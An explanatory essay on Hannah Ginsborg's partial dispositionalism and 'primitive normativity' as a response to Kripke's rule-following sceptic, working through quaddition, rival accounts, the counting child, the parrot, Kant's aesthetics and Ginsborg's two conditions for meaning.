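# Partial dispositionalism and primitive normativity: Hannah Ginsborg's account of meaning and rule-following

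## What puzzle about meaning does the view answer?

The problem of rule-following, in the philosophy of language and mind, concerns what it takes for a person to follow one rule rather than another and, by extension, to mean one thing rather than another by a word. Following a rule and meaning something by a word both involve a standard of correctness that covers cases the person has never met. A pupil who is adding 2 and has written 2, 4, 6, 8 goes on correctly with 10 and incorrectly with 11. A speaker who means green by "green" applies the word correctly to limes and incorrectly to ripe tomatoes, even if she has never seen a lime. Philosophers disagree about what in the pupil or the speaker sets this standard.

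Partial dispositionalism is the view that a speaker means something by a word if she tends to use it in a certain way and, each time she does, takes that use to be appropriate. Hannah Ginsborg, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) as a middle way between two older accounts that others had defended as replies to a puzzle in Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*.

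Kripke found the puzzle in section 201 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which states the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule". Claudine Verheggen recounts in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that most early readers of Kripke's book thought he had misread Wittgenstein, who in their view wanted to show that the paradox rests on a mistake. Later readers mostly set aside the question of interpretation and took up the problem for its own sake, as this report does.

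### Addition and quaddition

Suppose that every addition you have ever done involved numbers smaller than 57. (Some such limit holds for everyone, since there are infinitely many numbers and you have dealt with only some of them.) Now someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer "125". A sceptic, the imaginary opponent in Kripke's book, objects that you should have said "5". In the past, he suggests, you used "plus" and "+" for a different function, quaddition:

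x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The two functions give the same result for every pair of numbers you have handled so far. You answered "5" to 2 + 3 and "12" to 7 + 5, and both answers are right whichever function you had in mind. So your past answers cannot show which one you meant.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and he grants you a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because it is the sum, but it is the correct answer to the question you heard only if you mean addition by "+". The sceptic doubts that it is correct in the second sense. He lets you cite any fact about your behaviour or your mind in reply. He admits that his own hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but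 he says that if it is false, some fact about you must make it so, and he asks which one.

The skeptic asks about the past because the two of you could not hold the conversation if he began by doubting what your words mean now. But his argument does not depend on the past, since if no fact settled what you meant then, none settles what you mean today. It does not depend on arithmetic either. Kripke gives the example of "table", which might have meant *tabair* all along, where a tabair is a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is. If you have never been there, your use of the word fits both meanings.

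Ted Sider's handout *Kripke on Wittgenstein* puts Kripke's argument into two premises. The first is that no facts about me determine that "+" means addition rather than quaddition. The second is that if no facts determine this, then it is not true that I mean addition. Nearly all of the dispute is over the first premise, which Kripke supports by elimination. He considers and rejects some ten candidates, including past behaviour, instructions, mental images, dispositions and the simplicity of the addition hypothesis. He concludes that there is no fact about what I meant, which is a stronger claim than that I cannot know what I meant. But an argument by elimination works only if its list is complete, and Ginsborg's proposal relies on a possibility that she thinks Kripke never considered.

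Kripke called this result "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf he offered what he called a sceptical solution, in which one stops looking for a fact and instead describes when a community is entitled to say that someone means addition, roughly when her answers agree with everyone else's often enough. Ginsborg's account, like the two she wants to improve on, is a straight solution, which is one that identifies the missing fact.

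### Two challenges and two conditions

Kripke's sceptic asks what fact makes it true that you meant addition and not quaddition by "+", and why you should now answer "125" and not "5" to "68 + 57". This "should" is relative to your past use of "+". If you had meant quaddition, "5" would accord with that use, and giving it would not be a mistake in arithmetic.

These demands lead Kripke to two conditions that any candidate fact must meet. It must fix which uses of the word are correct in every case, including cases you have never thought about, so that "4" is correct for 2 + 2, "110" for 55 + 55, and "125" for 68 + 57. It must also show why your answer "125" is not arbitrary or, in Kripke's phrase, an "unjustified leap in the dark".

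According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), most philosophers accept the demand that meaning fix correct use, but they disagree about the demand for justification. Some read it as the claim that meanings impose obligations on speakers. Indrek Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, reads it as a demand that what a word means for a speaker guide her use of it and make that use rational from her own point of view. Paul Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, took a much weaker view, on which the "normativity" of meaning is a new name for the familiar fact that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. The difficulty of the puzzle depends a good deal on which reading we choose, since a fact might determine which answers are right without guiding anyone.

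Kripke also assumes that the challenges must be answered in a particular order. He writes that you are confident you should say "125" *because* you are confident that this accords with what you meant. If so, you must establish what you meant before you can say anything about what you ought to answer. Ginsborg denies this. She holds that "125" can be appropriate in light of your past answers whatever you meant by them, and even if you meant nothing.

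### Why a rule in the mind does not help

Most people first reply that they learned a rule, not a list of examples, and that the rule covers 68 + 57 as well as 2 + 3. In Kripke's example, the rule for adding x and y is to count out x marbles into one heap and y into another, push the heaps together and count the whole. It seems that someone with this instruction in mind cannot have meant quaddition.

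The sceptic now asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone formed it by joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is "5". Her past counting fits both meanings. If she explains "count" by a further rule, such as reciting the numerals in order while touching each marble once, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule as well. This leads to a regress of interpretations, in which each rule needs another to fix how to take it. The series either goes on forever or stops at a rule that nobody could take in a deviant way. If it stops, the sceptic can ask what rules out deviant interpretations of that last rule, which is the question he first asked about addition.

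The same problem arises if the instruction is a thought rather than a sentence. As Boghossian points out, a thought about how to use "+" helps to fix the meaning of "+" only if something has already fixed the content of the thought. The sceptic can therefore ask the same questions about the thought that he asked about the word. A picture doesn't help either, because a person can apply it in more than one way.

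### Dispositionalism

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as salt tends to dissolve in water. Dispositions seem to offer a way out of the regress because they operate without anyone interpreting them. They also go beyond past behaviour. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, and similarly, it may have been true before anyone asked you about 68 + 57 that you would have answered "125".

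Dispositionalism is the view that meaning something by a word is nothing more than being disposed to use it in a certain way. On this view, you mean addition by "+" if you are disposed to answer with the sum, and quaddition if you are disposed to answer with the result of quadding. Since you would have said "125", you meant addition. Kripke discusses this proposal at greater length than any other and raises three objections to it.

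The finitude objection is that your dispositions, like your past answers, are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic therefore redefines quaddition so that it matches addition for every pair of numbers small enough for you to handle and equals 5 beyond that. All your dispositions now fit both functions. A dispositionalist may reply that you would give the sum if you had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke answers that nobody knows what such a creature would say. She might go mad, or behave in a quus-like way. And if the dispositionalist adds that she would carry out her intention to add, he has assumed the fact he was meant to identify.

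According to the error objection, dispositionalism makes certain mistakes impossible. Suppose someone regularly forgets to carry, so that she answers "115" to 68 + 57 and "28" to 19 + 19. We would naturally say that she means addition and does it badly. But if the answers she is disposed to give determine what she means, then she means a different function, addition without carrying, and her answers are all correct. The dispositionalist would like to set aside the circumstances in which she slips, but this requires identifying the slips, and it is hard to see how he can do that without assuming that she means addition.

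Even if dispositionalists could answer the worries about finitude and error, the normativity objection would still stand. If you are disposed to say "125", it follows that you will say it, other things being equal, but not that you should. Kripke writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive", and he thought that almost all objections to the dispositional account came down to this one. Ginsborg illustrates the point with salt, which does not dissolve in saturated water. We can say that conditions were not ideal, but nobody thinks that the salt has failed to do as it ought. So an appeal to ideal conditions does not supply an "ought", even if it answers those worries. Ginsborg takes the normativity objection to be the most serious of Kripke's objections and, for the purposes of her 2011 paper, assumes that dispositionalists can answer the other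 two.

Later work suggests that Ginsborg was right to focus on how a disposition could make sense of a speaker's use of a word from the speaker's own point of view. According to Reiland, most current dispositionalists have moved from the meaning of words to the content of mental states, such as what makes a thought a thought about tables, where he sees no requirement that anything guide the thinker. The problems of finitude and error still arise there, but the move leaves Ginsborg's question about words unanswered.

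### Non-reductionism

The other straight solution, non-reductionism, rejects the sceptic's terms and holds that facts about meaning cannot be explained in more basic terms. On this view, you meant addition, and this fact does not consist in anything else, such as your behaviour, dispositions, images or feelings. Non-reductionism has no trouble with the "ought". If you mean addition, then "125" is the correct answer to 68 + 57, and the theory does not reduce your meaning to something that lacks normative force.

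Kripke grants that the proposal may be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate because it leaves the nature of this basic state "completely mysterious". Part of the mystery is how you know that you are in the state. You have no doubt that you mean addition, yet the state is not a sensation like a headache, which you notice by having it. It is also mysterious how a finite state of a finite mind could settle the answer to every possible addition, when you have never considered most of them and your brain has no room to store them one by one. Kripke does not see how any finite state could rule out a quus-like interpretation.

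Many philosophers find this treatment too quick. Colin McGinn objected that the sceptic's argument needs the premise that talk of meaning reduces to something else, which Kripke never defends. John McDowell borrows Wittgenstein's metaphor of "bedrock" and holds that we should not try to dig below facts about meaning. He traces the paradox to the assumption that understanding a sign requires interpreting it. Without that assumption, the regress of interpretations does not start. These replies have some force, because every view leaves something unexplained, and Kripke offers little more than the word "mysterious" to show that meaning is a bad place to stop explaining.

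Ginsborg has a different objection to non-reductionism, which is that it does not explain why what a person means bears on what she will say as well as on what she ought to say. If you know that a cashier means addition by "+", you expect her to ask for 125 when the goods cost 68 and 57, and you are usually right. Boghossian, himself sympathetic to non-reductionism, had worried that it does not explain how meaning something can cause a person to do anything. Crispin Wright had observed that states of meaning resemble dispositions, because both have to answer to an open-ended range of behaviour. A non-reductionist may reply that this connection to behaviour is also part of the nature of the basic state, but then the state has one more feature that the non-reductionist cannot explain.

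Ginsborg tries to explain how meaning is connected both with what a speaker will do and with what she ought to do. Dispositionalism leaves out the second connection and non-reductionism the first. To keep both, Ginsborg places bedrock a little lower than McDowell does, beneath facts about meaning but above mere behaviour. At this level a speaker already takes her responses to be appropriate, though she does not yet have a rule that they could follow.

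## What is a primitive sense of appropriateness?

*Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* holds that "125" can be appropriate whatever you meant by "plus". If Ginsborg is right, there must be a kind of "ought" that does not come from a meaning or a rule.

Ginsborg finds room for this in Kripke's own wording. She points out in *Going on as one ought* (2020) that he sometimes asks whether your answer agrees with your past use of "plus" and sometimes whether it agrees with your past meaning or intentions, and that he treats these as one question. But you and the sceptic agree about your past use, which is only a finite list of questions and answers, and disagree about what you meant. If "125" can be appropriate in light of the list alone, you can stay confident in that answer while the question of what you meant is still open.

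Kripke comes close to this possibility when he discusses an intelligence test in which the tester asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. He observes that indefinitely many rules fit those four numbers and concludes that there is no unique appropriate next number. Ginsborg objects that this inference assumes a number can be appropriate only by following from a rule that the earlier numbers exemplify. Kripke does not defend that assumption, and in her view he never considered the alternative. This is a gap in his argument, but Ginsborg still has to describe a case in which a person takes a response to be appropriate without basing that attitude on a rule.

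### The child who counts by twos

Ginsborg adapts her main example from a pupil in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. A child can recite the numerals well into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. She says "42" after "40", without hesitating and apparently sure of herself. Someone then stops her and asks whether she shouldn't have said "43".

Her reply will depend on how she learned. Suppose she could already do simple sums, and her teacher introduced counting by twos as repeatedly adding two, first to 2, then to 4, then to 6. She can then explain that she was adding two and that 40 and two make 42. Even if she doesn't have the words "rule" and "justification", she is citing a rule she was following and pointing out that her answer fits it.

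A small child learns to count by memorising the numerals up to 19 and then the decades, while adults encourage and correct her, and at some point she can carry on through stretches she has not memorised. Nobody tells her to add one to the previous number. She could learn to count by twos in the same way, by listening to other people and following their example. She might then go confidently from "40" to "42" and not even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" If we ask her to defend "42", she may have nothing to say, and not only because she lacks the vocabulary. She may have no conception of what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38".

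Ginsborg finds it plausible that this child would still be surprised and puzzled by the suggestion of "43", and would insist, with as much conviction as the child who knows the rule, that 42 "comes next" or "belongs" after 40. If so, this child is making a claim about what she ought to say given what she has said so far, and the claim does not seem to rest on any rule.

Ginsborg calls the kind of "ought" in this claim primitive normativity, which she defines, "very roughly", as normativity that does not depend on conformity to a rule one already recognises. The child has a sense of appropriateness when she takes her own response to fit the circumstances in this way. "42" fits only because of the particular sequence she has recited, but she can take it to fit without seeing that sequence as an instance of adding two. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg (2020) adds that the normativity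 is also primitive in that we can attribute an awareness of it to people who have not yet mastered a language. She thinks even a baby who learns to clap whenever an adult claps may, in some sense, recognise her own clap as the thing to do.

Whether children actually have this attitude is partly an empirical question, and in her 2011 paper Ginsborg relies mostly on what it is natural to imagine. She also holds that the child is entitled to her claim, which is stronger than saying that children tend to make such claims.

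### The sorting child and the parrot

Ginsborg's next example illustrates the primitive sense of appropriateness more clearly than the number example, where the child might seem to be doing arithmetic without knowing it. A child who has not yet mastered the word "green" watches an adult sort objects of various shapes and colours, and joins in by putting the green ones in a particular box. She takes it that the green spoon belongs in the box and that the blue spoon does not. She can't be relying on the rule that all the green things go in the box, because to grasp that rule she would already need the concept green. The same holds if she points to a green thing when her teacher says "green". She can take pointing to it to be the appropriate response to the word without yet knowing what the word means.

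Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, says that the child's awareness that each object belongs in the box need only be "potential". This makes the description easier to believe, since a child sorting a heap of beads is unlikely to judge each one. It also makes the attitude harder to detect, because a child who sorts in silence may or may not have it.

A trainer can similarly teach a parrot to say "green" when, and only when, it sees something green. Ginsborg attributes the parrot's success to two factors, its training and an innate tendency to respond to training in one way rather than another. The training explains why the bird says "green" rather than the German "grün", or why it pecks at a green thing rather than stepping on it when it hears the word. But the training does not explain which pattern the bird picks up. If all the objects the trainer used were green,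 opaque and inedible, the bird will typically still say "green" to a translucent green cup and a green apple, although its training fitted the narrower pattern just as well. It generalises by colour because of its innate tendency. Ginsborg calls this tendency a second-order disposition, meaning a disposition to acquire certain dispositions.

Ginsborg thinks that the child's responses also depend on both training and nature. Adults taught her to start reciting "2, 4, 6, 8" when she hears certain words, but her nature takes her from "40" to "42". We can imagine an abnormal child to whom "43" comes just as naturally after the same lessons, or one who uses "green" as we do except with spoons, calling only the blue ones "green". Ginsborg claims that no amount of training would lead a normal child to use "green" this way without explicit instructions about spoons.

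So far the child is no different from the parrot, and Ginsborg is content to explain the child's saying "42" in the same naturalistic way. But the child, unlike the parrot, also has a sense that her response is appropriate. In Ginsborg's metaphor, the parrot responds "blindly", whereas the child sees her response as fitting.

A primitive sense of appropriateness requires more than knowing what caused one's response. Ginsborg (2011), in *Inside and Outside Language*, adapts Wittgenstein's example of a builder and his assistant to show this. In her version, the builder's shout of "Slab" causes the assistant to fetch a slab, and the assistant knows that it does. He still only believes that the shout has a certain effect on him. To respond with understanding, he must also take the shout to make his response appropriate. As he picks up the slab he thinks, in effect, that *this* (what he is doing)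 is appropriate to *that* (what he heard), and he can think this before he has the concept of a slab. Feeling compelled to bring the slab is not enough, since someone under hypnosis might feel the same compulsion, and we would not say on that basis that he understood the word.

Ginsborg uses children because they give the clearest cases, but Kripke's puzzle concerns adults, and she thinks adults have the sense of appropriateness too. An adult who counts by twos knows the rule and can appeal to it. She can also simply take "42" after "40" to fit what came before, whether or not she assumes she was following that rule rather than some quus-like variant. Ginsborg thinks "125" is appropriate to your earlier answers to "plus" questions in the same way.

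### An attitude that does not steer

On Ginsborg's account, "42" strikes the child as right because her natural tendency leads her to say it, though one might suppose the reverse. If her tendency had led her to "43", she would have felt the same about "43".

Ginsborg has a good reason for this reversal. If the child used the sense of appropriateness to decide what to say, it would work like an inner instruction. The sceptic could then ask what fixes the instruction's meaning, and the regress of interpretations would begin again. If the attitude merely accompanies the response, the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret.

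The drawback is that the attitude seems to play little role. Without it, a child with the same tendencies would still say "42". Ginsborg insists that the attitude makes a difference to the child's behaviour, but she describes that difference with the metaphor of not responding blindly. In her examples, the attitude shows most clearly when the child protests at being challenged. That is a rather weak sign of it, since a parrot could presumably learn to squawk when its trainer contradicts it. The account therefore relies on the intuition that a response with the attitude is intelligent in a way that the same response without it is not.

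Ginsborg contrasts "appropriate" with "not appropriate", which is broader than "inappropriate". It covers mistakes, but also responses that nobody would assess as right or wrong. If the builder's assistant sneezed on hearing "Slab", or if the shout startled a bird and it flew off, neither response would be appropriate to the shout, and neither would be an error. Similarly, the child who says "42" need not think that another child who says "43" has made a mistake. She has to deny that "43" is appropriate, but for all she knows he is saying a word at random. To regard him as mistaken she needs a further assumption, for example that he is also following the add-two rule.

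Ginsborg needs this contrast to avoid circularity. She wants to explain what it is to mean something by a word partly in terms of the sense of appropriateness, and she thinks a use of a word can be a mistake only if the word already means something. If taking a response to be appropriate involved the idea of a mistake, she would be assuming what she set out to explain.

Ginsborg's examples do not always fit the contrast easily. *Aesthetic Normativity and Knowing How To Go On* describes a child who has been sorting toy animals and objects that a spotted dog "doesn't belong" with the cats. Another example involves Cuisenaire rods, which are wooden rods whose lengths stand for the numbers one to ten. A child who has laid out the two, the four, the six and the eight is confident that the ten comes next and that a playmate who reaches for the nine is going on "wrong" (the quotation marks are Ginsborg's).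 *Wittgenstein on Going On* describes the pupil in the *Investigations* who writes 1004 after 1000 as going wrong in a primitive sense, meaning that he simply fails to accord with what he did before. A child who protests seems to be doing more than registering the absence of a quality, and most observers would say that she was correcting a mistake, although all of these examples can be read as bare denials that something fits. Ginsborg says only that the idea of a mistake is absent "in the first instance", so she can allow that it arrives early, but she must maintain that the sense of appropriateness could exist without it.

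### Other descriptions of the child

On the most deflationary description, the counting child has no normative attitude at all. Her apparent sense of appropriateness is a complex of feelings, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval, and she differs from the parrot only in psychological refinement. Ginsborg objects that this makes it hard to see how counting and sorting could help a child acquire rules and concepts. A parrot can become very reliable at picking out green things without coming any closer to grasping what they have in common. For sorting to help the child grasp this, she has to see green things as in some sense belonging together, and pleasure at approval does not amount to that. This objection will not persuade someone who thinks that grasping the concept green just is being able to tell green things from others.

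At the other extreme, one could say that the child grasps the add-two rule but cannot put it into words. "42" then seems right to her because she tacitly recognises that it obeys the rule. Ginsborg objects that the child could not then come to grasp the rule by practising counting by twos, since she would need to grasp it in order to count that way. Practice would only make her better at displaying what she already knew, and we would need another explanation of how she came to know it.

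Ginsborg finds the same thought in *Zettel*, a collection of Wittgenstein's remarks. An imaginary interlocutor says that someone who knows how to continue a series grasps the rule intuitively. Wittgenstein asks why we should say that he grasps the rule, and not just how he now ought to go on. Ginsborg uses the point against McDowell, the non-reductionist who takes facts about meaning as bedrock. McDowell describes a person who writes out the series as putting her understanding of "add 2" into practice. But Wittgenstein's example is a pupil who is still learning what the instruction means. Ginsborg adds that Wittgenstein could have illustrated the repeated application of a rule with a simpler example, such as calling one thing after another "red". When someone continues a series, by contrast, each step responds to the steps before it.

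Ginsborg admits that she cannot definitively rule out either the deflationary description or the unspoken rule. She prefers her own description mainly because it promises to solve Kripke's puzzle, whereas she thinks that the deflationary description leads back to dispositionalism and the unspoken rule to non-reductionism. The example of the counting child therefore makes primitive normativity intelligible, but does not provide evidence for it as an experiment would. Whether we should accept the notion depends largely on how well it deals with the puzzle.

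Cognitive scientists often explain abilities like the child's by subpersonal rules, which her brain represents but she cannot consult, much as linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition explain how people produce grammatical sentences. Ginsborg is willing to grant that the child's cognitive system contains a subpersonal add-two rule, and she suggests that training may work, in children and parrots alike, by building such mechanisms. The rule might explain why the child says "42", but it could not be her ground for taking "42" to be appropriate, because she has no access to it and so cannot recognise that her answer accords with it.

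The last alternative appeals to sameness. David Lewis suggested in 1983 that a person who adds carries on as before once the numbers become large, while a person who quadds starts to do something else. He thought this naive answer to Kripke was correct. On this view, the child takes "42" to be appropriate because she takes herself to be doing the same as before. A common objection is that things are always the same in some particular respect, so the child would need to have a respect in mind, such as adding the same number each time. Ginsborg does not use this objection. She asks us to accept an appropriateness that needs no particular respect, and she sees no ground for denying Lewis a similarity that needs none either.

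Ginsborg herself objects that recognising "42" as the same is not yet taking it to be appropriate. The child must also think that the situation calls for doing the same, which amounts to grasping a rule such as "do the same as before". The sceptic's challenge then applies again, because he can suggest that by "same" the child meant *quame*, where doing the quame thing after 40 requires her to say "43".

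In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, she also argues that the idea of sameness cannot explain our sense of which step is appropriate. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes out 1, 3, 5, 7 from the formula 2x − 1 and wonders whether he is always doing the same thing or something different every time. According to Ginsborg, a person can be unsure about this and still know what to write next. Besides, children learn the word "same" through exercises like fetching things of one colour or continuing a pattern of dots, and to learn from these they must already be able to recognise each step as the correct one.

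The same doubt might seem to apply to "appropriate", since perhaps the child used to mean *quappropriate*. Ginsborg answers that the child never gave herself the rule "go on appropriately", so it does not matter what she once meant by the word. The philosopher Adrian Haddock has raised a related worry about a regress. If a child can learn "same" only by recognising correct steps, it may seem that she can learn "correct" only by recognising correct steps in the use of "correct". Ginsborg replies that children learn "right" and "wrong" through their association with a tone of voice or a gesture, not by extending them from sample cases. On her view, a child does not have to learn to understand these natural signs, just as she does not have to learn to look where a finger is pointing. This is a plausible account of how the words get attached to an attitude that the child already has, but it does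 not explain the attitude, since a dog also responds to a sharp "No!".

Ginsborg does not claim to explain the primitive sense of appropriateness. She accepts that taking a response to be appropriate is having a thought, and that her account presupposes the capacity for such thoughts. To that extent she sides with the non-reductionists, but she asks us to accept only one basic attitude of this kind, not a separate basic fact for each thing a speaker can mean.

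### Kant on beauty

An "ought" without a rule sounds less strange in connection with beauty. Ginsborg found the idea in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790), which contrasts judging that something is beautiful with finding it agreeable. In Ginsborg's examples, someone who says that Lagavulin whisky is delicious will happily accept that other people dislike it, and would not mind rephrasing the remark as "I like the taste of Lagavulin". By contrast, someone who finds a cherry tree in blossom beautiful takes it that everyone who sees the tree ought to respond with pleasure, as she does.

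In *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant defines the beautiful as "that which, apart from concepts, is represented as the Object of a universal delight". He argues that if my delight does not come from any inclination or personal interest, I can find no private ground for it, and so I regard the object as containing a ground of delight for everybody.

"Apart from concepts" means that I do not demand other people's agreement on the ground that the tree meets some criterion. Nobody can prove that a thing is beautiful, and I cannot learn it from a friend, as I can learn the colour of the blossom. Kant compares critics to cooks. Even if you list every ingredient of a dish and assure me that I like them all, I will still want to taste it. He also compares judging a thing beautiful with seeing a drop of water move inside a rock crystal, where I likewise expect everyone to see what I see. But there,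 as Ginsborg notes, I can back up my demand, because there either is a drop in the crystal or there isn't, and we could crack it open to find out. With the cherry tree I make the same demand and have nothing comparable to point to. The counting child is in a similar position when she insists on "42".

Kant thought that judgements of beauty revealed something about judgement in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, he distinguishes a "determining" role, in which judgement brings particular things under existing concepts, from a "reflecting" role. Ginsborg takes the reflecting role to be one in which our judgements about particular things first make concepts possible. On her reading, this capacity appears by itself in judgements of beauty. She thinks we could not acquire any rule or concept unless we could first take our responses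 to particular cases to be as they ought to be. She applied this idea to perception before applying it to Kripke. The abstract of a 2006 paper, reproduced by the Diversity Reading List, describes a perceiver's awareness that her experience is appropriate to its object, in a sense "more primitive than truth".

Ginsborg acknowledges that the parallel has limits. Pleasure in a cherry tree doesn't help anyone classify it, whereas the child's response to a spotted dog helps her classify the dog, and nobody supposes that she sorts dogs by aesthetic sensitivity. In the later paper on aesthetics, Ginsborg also argues in the opposite direction, defending the idea that we ought to find certain things beautiful by appeal to the child who knows how to go on. The comparison doesn't much help a reader who doubts that there is an "ought" in either case.

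Ginsborg's reading of Kant is also open to dispute. *Universality Without Normativity*, a paper on Kant's judgements of taste, argues that his theory is plausible only if the demand for agreement is not normative. If that is right, Kant's theory offers no parallel to the child who says "42". Ginsborg's reasons for describing the child as she does are unaffected, since none of them relies on Kant's authority.

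## How do dispositions and a sense of appropriateness add up to meaning?

If "125" fits your past answers whatever you meant by "plus", you have a reply to Kripke's second challenge, which asks why you should now say "125". You still owe the sceptic an answer to the first challenge, because you have not named a fact that made it true that you meant addition. Ginsborg's answer is a modified dispositionalism. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* she proposes that a speaker means addition by "plus" if

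1. she is reliably disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum, and
2. in giving each answer, she takes it to be primitively appropriate in light of her past uses of "plus".

Ginsborg intends this as an account of what it is to mean addition. The speaker does not need a definition of addition, and nothing in her mind has to guide her answers. The same goes for other words and for rules. To mean green by "green" is to be reliably disposed to apply the word to green things and to take the word to fit each time. To grasp the add-two rule is to be reliably disposed to count by twos with the same attitude. Ginsborg accepts that we often refuse to credit people with a rule or concept until they can put it into words, but she thinks a child who counts reliably by twos already has the rule in a less demanding sense.

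The attitude in the second condition need only be potential, as with the child who sorts objects, so a cashier who adds up hundreds of prices a day need not stop to judge each answer. Ginsborg's later work on Kripke and Wittgenstein combines the two conditions, so that to grasp a meaning is, roughly, to be disposed to recognise particular uses as appropriate to earlier ones. Ginsborg finds a model for this in section 187 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone claims to have known all along that the pupil should write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein takes this to mean that the person making the claim would have answered "1002" if asked.

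### What each condition contributes

The disposition determines which meaning the word has. A speaker who means addition and one who means quaddition both take their answers to be appropriate, but they are disposed to give different answers.

The sense of appropriateness explains why the word means anything at all to the speaker. Ginsborg argues for this in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity* by expanding the example of the builder and his assistant. In her version, the assistant sometimes lifts a tarpaulin from newly delivered stones and says "Slab", "Block", "Pillar" or "Beam", depending on what he finds. He does this reliably, and he reliably fetches the stones the builder calls for. An automaton or a man under hypnosis could do the same. We could infer from the automaton's "Slab" that there is a slab under the tarpaulin, as we infer fire from smoke, but we would not say that the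 automaton meant anything by the sound.

In *Inside and Outside Language*, Ginsborg imagines an assistant who is fluent in a language that does not include the word "Slab". He knows from some other signal that he should fetch a slab, but a psychological quirk prevents him from lifting one unless he hears the sound "Slab", which helps him much as a grunt helps a weightlifter. He responds to the sound with perfect regularity and understands plenty of other words, but he does not understand this one. Ginsborg thinks he lacks the sense of appropriateness.

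These cases appeal to intuition, and Ginsborg presents the intuition as an obstacle for dispositionalists to overcome, not as a refutation. A dispositionalist might say that the assistant has too few dispositions, and that he also needs others, such as a disposition to say "Sorry, I meant block" when he looks again and sees that he has misidentified a stone. Ginsborg replies that if a few dispositions are not enough for meaning, it is hard to see how adding more of the same could help. I think this reply is too quick, because a large system can have features that no small part of it has. But dispositionalists who rely on complexity still have to say which further dispositions would make a noise a meaningful word.

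### How a wrong answer becomes a mistake

Ginsborg thinks her two conditions also answer Kripke's normativity objection, on a modest reading of it. On this reading, a word's having a meaning makes it possible to describe uses of the word as correct or mistaken. An account of meaning has to explain how it does that, and dispositionalism doesn't. She doesn't take the objection to be that meaning gives you a reason to speak in a certain way, since people can have good reasons to use a word incorrectly. She also doesn't think that meaning something today commits you to anything tomorrow, because you could give "plus" a new meaning overnight, and then "5" might be the correct answer.

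Suppose you are disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You forget to carry the 1 and answer "115". A dispositionalist can say that this is not the sum and that it is not the answer you were disposed to give, but neither description implies that you did anything wrong.

Because you have a sense of appropriateness, we can also say that "115" is not what you were disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg holds that this is enough to give content to the idea that you made a mistake. If nothing interferes and you answer "125", you do what you are disposed to regard as appropriate, so we can call your answer correct. Salt that fails to dissolve in saturated water makes no mistake, because it has no attitude to its own dissolving. The explanation depends on counting "125" as the answer you are disposed to find appropriate, even if you felt quite sure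 of "115" when you gave it.

You can now answer the first challenge by saying that you meant addition and not quaddition because you were disposed to give the sum and to take yourself, in giving it, to be answering as you ought in the primitive sense. If you now say "5", your answer is incorrect relative to what you meant, because it is not the one you were then disposed to regard as appropriate.

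Ginsborg also thinks this explains how a finite mind can mean something that covers infinitely many cases. You can't have thought in advance of every possible sum, but you can be disposed to regard each one as appropriate when the question comes up. This assumes that people have dispositions covering numbers too large for them to handle, and *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) denies that Ginsborg has shown they do.

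### The speaker who means quaddition without knowing it

The answer that fits your past uses of a word is usually also the answer that conforms to what you meant by it. To separate the two, Ginsborg supposes that the sceptic's hypothesis is true of you now, so that you mean quaddition by "+" without realising it. You are disposed to answer "5" to 68 + 57 and to take "5" to be what you ought to say, given your earlier answers. Nobody has noticed anything odd because every question you have met so far involved numbers below 57.

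When you answer "5", you are correct, because "68 + 57 = 5" is true as you use the signs, and "125" would have been a mistake. But Ginsborg holds that you are still not answering as you ought in the primitive sense, because the answer that fits your earlier ones is "125".

Ginsborg doesn't think that if "5" expresses a truth in your language, it must be what you ought to say. That follows only if you ought to say what is true, and this "ought" has to come from some further principle, such as a moral rule against lying. Even if we accept such a principle, the resulting "ought" is different from the one that connects "125" with your past answers.

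The case shows two features of the account. First, meaning depends on what a speaker takes to be appropriate, whether or not she is right. You are wrong to think that "5" fits your past answers, but your thinking so is part of what makes it true that you mean quaddition. Second, Ginsborg holds that "125" is appropriate today because of the answers you gave yesterday, not because you meant addition by them. She relies here on the intuition that "42" belongs after "40" whether or not anyone has mentioned adding two. Many philosophers would expect the opposite, since a list of answers seems to make nothing appropriate until we know what the speaker meant by them.

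### Words with stipulated meanings

Ginsborg admits that her account does not cover every word. Suppose you introduce a new sign, "*", and stipulate that it stands for quaddition. You may then become disposed to answer "5" to 68 * 57, but you will do so because of your stipulation, without feeling that "5" fits your earlier answers in the way that "42" fits after "40". Unless you only ever use the sign for numbers below 57, you will not take any of your answers to be primitively appropriate, so you fail the second condition even though you plainly mean quaddition by "*". Ginsborg says that in this case your meaning quaddition consists in having made the stipulation, and perhaps in being disposed to follow it.

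Ginsborg therefore restricts the account to words, such as "plus" and "green", that people can come to use meaningfully through the natural processes by which children acquire their first language. This restriction is reasonable, because we make stipulations in words that already have meanings, and the account could explain those meanings. It also means that the unknowing quadder is purely imaginary, since she holds that people can come to mean quaddition only by stipulating it.

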